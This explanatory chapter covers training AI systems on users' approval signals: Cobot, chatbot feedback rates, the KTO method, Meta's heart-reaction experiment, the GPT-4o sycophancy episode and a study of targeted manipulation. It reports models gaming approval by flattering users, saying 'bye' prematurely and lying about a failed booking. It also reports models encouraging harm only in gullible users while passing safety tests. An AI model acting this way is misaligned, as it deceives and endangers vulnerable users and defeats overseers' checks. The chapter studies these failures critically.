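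Researchers can also test whether people recognise an agent from its summary. *From Actions to Words* (2025) asked people to match written and video summaries to short clips of three agents: one goal-directed, one short-sighted and one random. Matching is a stricter test than asking people which summary they prefer, but it is easier than predicting what an agent will do in a new situation.

The participants in these summary studies had not trained the agents, so they had no reason to hope that their own teaching had worked. The agents had also finished training. If an agent is still learning from its replay buffer, a summary may be out of date after a few updates. A designer who wants the trainer to rely on a summary would have to freeze the policy first, and make a new summary whenever training resumes.

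## Deployed systems: online characters and chatbot approval buttons

People who train an agent in an experiment know they are training it and usually have little else to do. Users of deployed systems are chatting, writing code or asking for advice, and few of them press an approval button. Companies can still collect a lot of feedback because their systems have so many users, but they have found that a model can receive more approval while becoming less helpful.

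### Cobot in LambdaMOO

In May 2000, a program called Cobot began learning from the users of LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people move between rooms, talk and type actions such as "hug". Cobot stayed mostly in the Living Room, a public room that usually held 5 to 20 people. It was already popular for answering questions about who talked to whom. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2001) describe in *Cobot* what happened when they let it act unprompted and learn from how users responded.

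Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could introduce two users, comment on the mood of the room, raise one of several topics, start a "roll call" (a word game in which people sign up to a shared opinion) or stay silent. Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time. Cobot also counted a hug as a weaker reward and a spank as a weaker punishment, and it summed repeated signals, so the feedback was not strictly binary. Its policy was a linear model, not a deep network.

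Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of the people in the room. The researchers expected a few users to do most of the training and did not want those users to determine how Cobot treated everyone else.

As predicted, users gave little feedback. Cobot took 63,123 actions in five months, and 3,171 of them, or about one in 20, received feedback. Of the 254 people who gave any, 218 gave it 20 times or fewer and only 15 gave it at least 50 times. One person, "User M", responded to 594 actions, nearly a fifth of those that received feedback.

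For most users, Cobot learned a policy close to choosing at random. For User M, it learned to start roll calls 99 per cent of the time. For User S, who had responded to only 69 actions, it learned to comment on the room 38 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent if it had chosen at random. Cobot's behaviour shifted towards these preferences whenever either user was present. A dedicated user could therefore teach it a simple preference with a few dozen signals, although choosing among nine prepared actions is much easier than composing a reply.

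Users M and S gave less feedback as Cobot learned what they liked, so the fall in average reward over the five months did not necessarily mean that learning had failed, as it normally would. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) explains that satisfied users saw no need to keep rewarding correct behaviour or to punish an occasional mistake. Users also grew bored with actions they had once enjoyed. The researchers therefore judged learning by comparing each person's rewards with the policy Cobot had learned for that person.

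Some users complained that Cobot filled the room with unwanted text or had changed how people behaved. The researchers added a command that silenced it for a while, and they let some regulars make it ignore particular people.

### How often people rate a chatbot

Chatbot users press approval buttons even less often than Cobot's users gave feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 software developers who used a coding assistant at Google. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down about 200 times in nine weeks, roughly one click for every two people. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counted dislikes in a Chinese assistant whose users had agreed to share their conversations. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports how often people add a heart to a message in Meta's chatbot.

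| System | Signal | How often people used it |
|---|---|---|
| Cobot | Reward or punishment | 5% of actions |
| Google's coding assistant | Thumbs up or down | 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations |
| Chinese assistant | Dislike | 65 times in 40,000 sessions |
| Meta AI | Heart ("love") | About 0.1% of messages |

Users seem to rate few replies mainly because doing so doesn't help them. Nam and colleagues attribute the low rate to developers' reluctance to interrupt their work. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a 2026 study of eBay's tools, found that requests for feedback often gave no clear benefit to the user. Its example is a message saying that feedback will "help improve the model", which mainly describes a benefit to the company. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), several chatbot users said it was hard to explain why a reply was wrong, so a button at least spares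 them that work.

People often show dissatisfaction without pressing a button. Hong and colleagues identified 15,110 repeated or rephrased questions in the sessions that contained 65 dislikes. Signs of satisfaction are rarer because satisfied people often just leave, and *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive remarks in only 1.25 per cent of users' messages. A program can look for such remarks, but *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes them as a noisy signal to learn from.

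These studies show more about when people click than about who clicks. Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in conversations about personal writing, recommendations and bonding with the AI, and that people often used them to end a chat warmly. A model trained on hearts therefore learns mostly from those kinds of conversation.

A reply that most users like can receive more disapprovals than approvals if users who dislike it are more likely to click. Suppose a million users see a reply and 90 per cent of them like it. If one in 1,000 of those who like it clicks thumbs-up and one in 100 of those who dislike it clicks thumbs-down, the company receives 900 approvals and 1,000 disapprovals.

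### A user is not a trainer

Someone who trains a robot in an experiment watches it improve and can correct the effects of earlier feedback. A chatbot user normally judges one reply without seeing an alternative or how the model has changed, and may do so before finding out whether the advice was good.

The user doesn't usually mean to teach anything either. A heart may mean "thank you" or "goodbye", and a thumbs-down may express annoyance at a refusal that was correct. Sound designers also used approval buttons for purposes other than judging, but they could hear the agent's next move and respond to it. A chatbot user may never see what a click changed, because the company combines the click with many others and trains a new version of the model later.

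The new version then reaches people who never clicked. Cobot could limit this problem by learning a separate policy for each person, but a company that trains one model for everyone has to settle conflicts between users' preferences. A reply can also affect people outside the conversation who can't rate it, such as the partner of someone who asks whether to end a relationship.

### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

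A chatbot is an agent whose state is the conversation so far (x) and whose action is a reply (y). Its policy is a language model that gives every possible reply a probability. Many methods for training such models on human judgments require pairs of replies to the same prompt, with the better one labeled. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), for example, makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. Approval buttons rarely produce such pairs because each user normally sees only one reply to each prompt.

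Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only single replies labelled "desirable" or "undesirable". It compares the model in training, π_θ, with a fixed starting model, π_ref. The comparison gives each reply an implied reward:

r = log(π_θ(y|x) ÷ π_ref(y|x))

This is positive if training has made the reply more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. KTO then gives the reply a value, v:

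- **Desirable reply:** v = λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀))
- **Undesirable reply:** v = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r))

The function σ(u) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much desirable and undesirable labels count, and β sets how quickly the value levels off. The training loss is the average of λ − v over all the labelled replies, where λ is the weight for each reply's label. Training reduces the loss by making desirable replies more likely and undesirable ones less likely.

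The reference point, z₀, is the average of r over replies written by the model being trained, and it measures how far the model as a whole has moved from its starting point. Generating these replies would be slow, so KTO estimates z₀ by matching prompts with replies to other prompts and averaging their implied rewards, with 0 as the minimum. If the model indiscriminately makes many replies more likely, z₀ rises too and cancels the gain, so the model has to learn what distinguishes the desirable ones.

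Suppose a user approves of a 200-word reply, and training has made each word 5 per cent more likely. Then r is 200 × log 1.05, or about 9.8. If z₀ is 2, β is 0.1 and both weights are 1, the value is σ(0.78), or 0.69, and the loss is 0.31, down from 0.5 before training, when r and z₀ were both 0. If the user had disapproved, the same change would have raised the loss to 0.69, and further training would push the reply's probability back down.

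A reply has the most influence on the model when r is close to z₀. With β at 0.1, a desirable reply whose r is 50 below z₀ has less than 3 per cent of the maximum influence. This protects the model from some mislabelled replies, but it may also cause the model to ignore correct labels that are hard to learn from.

KTO is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose *prospect theory* describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point and feel losses more strongly. But KTO doesn't have to weight losses more heavily. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally got the best results when desirable replies had 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones. With ten thumbs-downs for every thumbs-up, each thumbs-up would count 10 to 15 times as much as each thumbs-down. They suggest giving more weight to undesirable replies when avoiding harm matters most.

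Unlike the baseline in COACH, which interprets praise as "better than usual", KTO's reference point tracks changes in probability, not quality. If someone praised a reply last month because it improved on the model's earlier answers, KTO still treats that reply as desirable after the model has learned to write better ones.

### KTO compared with training on pairs

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained versions of the same model with KTO and DPO. To get binary labels, they split each pair and called the preferred reply desirable and the other undesirable. In one version, KTO saw only one reply from each pair. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four standard tests:

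| Test | DPO | KTO | KTO with one reply per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |

They also had GPT-4 judge replies from models with 1 to 30 billion weights. KTO was significantly better than DPO for Llama models with 7 and 30 billion weights, but the two didn't differ significantly for the Pythia family of models. When the models first trained on examples of good replies, the two methods performed about equally well. For the 7-billion-weight Llama model, KTO still beat DPO after the researchers discarded 90 per cent of the desirable replies.

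These results show that training doesn't need preference pairs, but they are weaker evidence about approval buttons because the labels came from research datasets, and those behind the table were synthetic. Dataset labelers have to judge every reply they are given, whereas chatbot users can ignore nearly all of them. Ethayarajh and colleagues call for tests in real use. They expect DPO to do better when preferences are consistent, and KTO when they are noisy or contradictory.

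When feedback conflicts, KTO tends to favour the majority, which its inventors recognise may be unfair to everyone else. They also warn that the people who give feedback may not represent the population.

*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applied KTO to language models that refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it word by word. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) showed that, for a program that only sorts inputs into two classes, KTO becomes a variant of logistic regression, a standard statistical method. This variant learns less from examples that the program already classifies confidently.

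### Training on "love" reactions at Meta

Han and colleagues trained on real users' reactions instead of research labels. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. A rise of 10 percentage points in a new user's share of hearts was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5 per cent for thumbs-up. This correlation doesn't show that getting users to give more hearts would make them stay.

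Instead of using KTO, the researchers trained a separate model to predict whether a reply would get a heart, using a million examples, 100,000 of which had one. Every reply without a heart counted as a 0, so the method treated a missing heart as a failure to please, even when the reply was a correct refusal. The resulting model sometimes gave valid refusals low scores.

Its predictions were nevertheless accurate on average. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predicted scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often real users gave hearts. This correlation doesn't mean it could predict one person's reaction to one reply.

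They then trained a language model with 70 billion weights on three rewards: helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on hearts varied. Users were randomly assigned to one of three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts:

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
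| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Both increases in hearts were statistically significant. Because hearts are rare, the 28 per cent increase amounted to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Safety scores also fell in both versions trained on hearts. These results don't fit well with the claim in the paper's introduction that training gained hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

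The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. But messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to get a heart, and the model learned to say goodbye when the user wasn't leaving. It sometimes answered a greeting as if the chat were over, and the version with the highest weight on hearts could say "bye" turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

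Meta's model tried to finish too early because people gave praise at the end. This is the reverse of a positive circuit, in which an agent avoids finishing a task to keep collecting praise.

Han and colleagues reduced the problem by lowering the weight on hearts. They consider the version with a weight of 0.1 a good balance and report that it did not visibly exploit the reward, although it output "bye" nearly three times as often as the original. They also propose rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply scores well for helpfulness, but they had not tested this and describe the full problem as unsolved.

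### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Meta found its side effects in a controlled test, but OpenAI discovered a more serious one after releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

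OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other changes affected the model's use of memory and newer data. OpenAI believes all these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It says that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift. The account includes no experiment that isolates the thumbs reward, so it doesn't show how much of the change that reward caused.

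OpenAI's checks missed the problem. Its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of its release tests specifically measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly" off, but OpenAI trusted the positive results and released the update.

OpenAI also uses thumbs ratings, among other measures, to compare model versions in user tests. If people tend to approve of flattery, a reward based on their ratings will encourage it, and the result will look like an improvement in a test based on the same ratings. A larger test would measure that preference more precisely but would not show that it was a problem.

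OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its longer account, it promised to test for sycophancy before releases, take testers' impressions more seriously and block a release over behaviour problems even when user tests look good. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it still describes as "often useful".

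### Simulated users who approve of harmful replies

Flattery works on many users, but a model could also behave badly only with the users who reward bad behavior. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this before the GPT-4o episode in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. They then trained it with KTO on the best- and worst-rated conversations and repeated the process with the updated model.

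| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for something harmful they wanted to do | To encourage them |
| Booking a trip | A successful booking, though the booking tool had failed | To lie that it had worked, or talk them out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | A good short-term experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
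| Political questions | Agreement with their views | To agree even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights.

In these first experiments, every user rewarded such behaviour. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that only 2 per cent of users did. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others were independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2 per cent and treated everyone else appropriately. This still happened when the researchers left out the direct statement that these users were gullible, because the model could use other cues.

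A calculation shows why such behaviour is hard to notice. Suppose 2 per cent of users are susceptible to harmful encouragement, and 90 per cent of them approve when they get it. Only 30 per cent of them approve of good advice, compared with 80 per cent of other users. If the model gives everyone good advice, its overall approval rate is 79 per cent. If it gives harmful encouragement to the susceptible users only, the rate rises to 80.2 per cent, and a company watching the average would see a small improvement.

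This risk is smaller with paid raters because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge it. In a chat, the user who clicks the approval button also wrote the messages the model is responding to.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. One was to mix in ordinary safety training, which did little to stop the harmful behaviour even when it made up 75 per cent of the data. It did improve the models' scores on safety tests, which could give a company false confidence.

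The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm and a version that used the rejected conversations as undesirable examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was best in every setting. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to discourage people from travelling instead, which was harder for the filter to detect. In other settings, the model learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that had passed the filter.

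Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little change after the harmful training. When only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, they showed no difference from the original model. The researchers also asked the model to write out its reasoning, but this was not a reliable warning either, because the model usually justified harmful advice as good for the user.

The main limitation is that no real people took part. The researchers designed the settings so that harmful replies could win approval, and they acknowledge that the risky-advice setup was unrealistic. The experiment therefore can't show how often real users would reward such replies, or how likely a company's full training process is to produce this behaviour. It does show that a susceptible minority of users can be enough to produce it, and that good average ratings don't rule it out. The GPT-4o episode makes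 it more plausible that such flattery arises in practice, but OpenAI's account doesn't report that the model targeted vulnerable people.

### Checking approval against other evidence

Since buttons produce so little feedback, companies may want to use other programs to supply the missing judgments. At Google, Nam and colleagues used a language model to detect approval or frustration in developers' next messages. It found a signal in about 8 per cent of turns, over 13 times as many as had button feedback. Its labels, including neutral ones, agreed with human judgments 75 per cent of the time. About seven times as many messages were negative as positive, probably because developers need to follow up on poor replies more often than on good ones.

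By mid-2026, even strong models were not very good at predicting what real users would dislike. Hong and colleagues tested 26 models on 1,000 conversations with positive feedback and 1,000 with negative feedback. All 26 predicted approval too often. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 89 per cent of the positive cases but only 62 per cent of the negative ones. A model the researchers trained specifically for the task had a smaller gap, recognising 82 per cent of the positive cases and 72 per cent of the negative ones.

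Better prediction would help a company estimate what silent users think, but it wouldn't solve OpenAI's problem. A program that perfectly predicted thumbs-ups would presumably have favoured the April 2025 update, because the people who tested the update liked it. To find out whether users approve of replies that are bad for them, a company must first judge the replies by something other than approval.

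*Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses this approach with ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. It identifies conversations that could disempower the user, then compares the share of thumbs-up ratings in those conversations with the share across all conversations. Because the classification doesn't depend on whether the user was pleased, the comparison can reveal a conflict that an average approval rate would hide.
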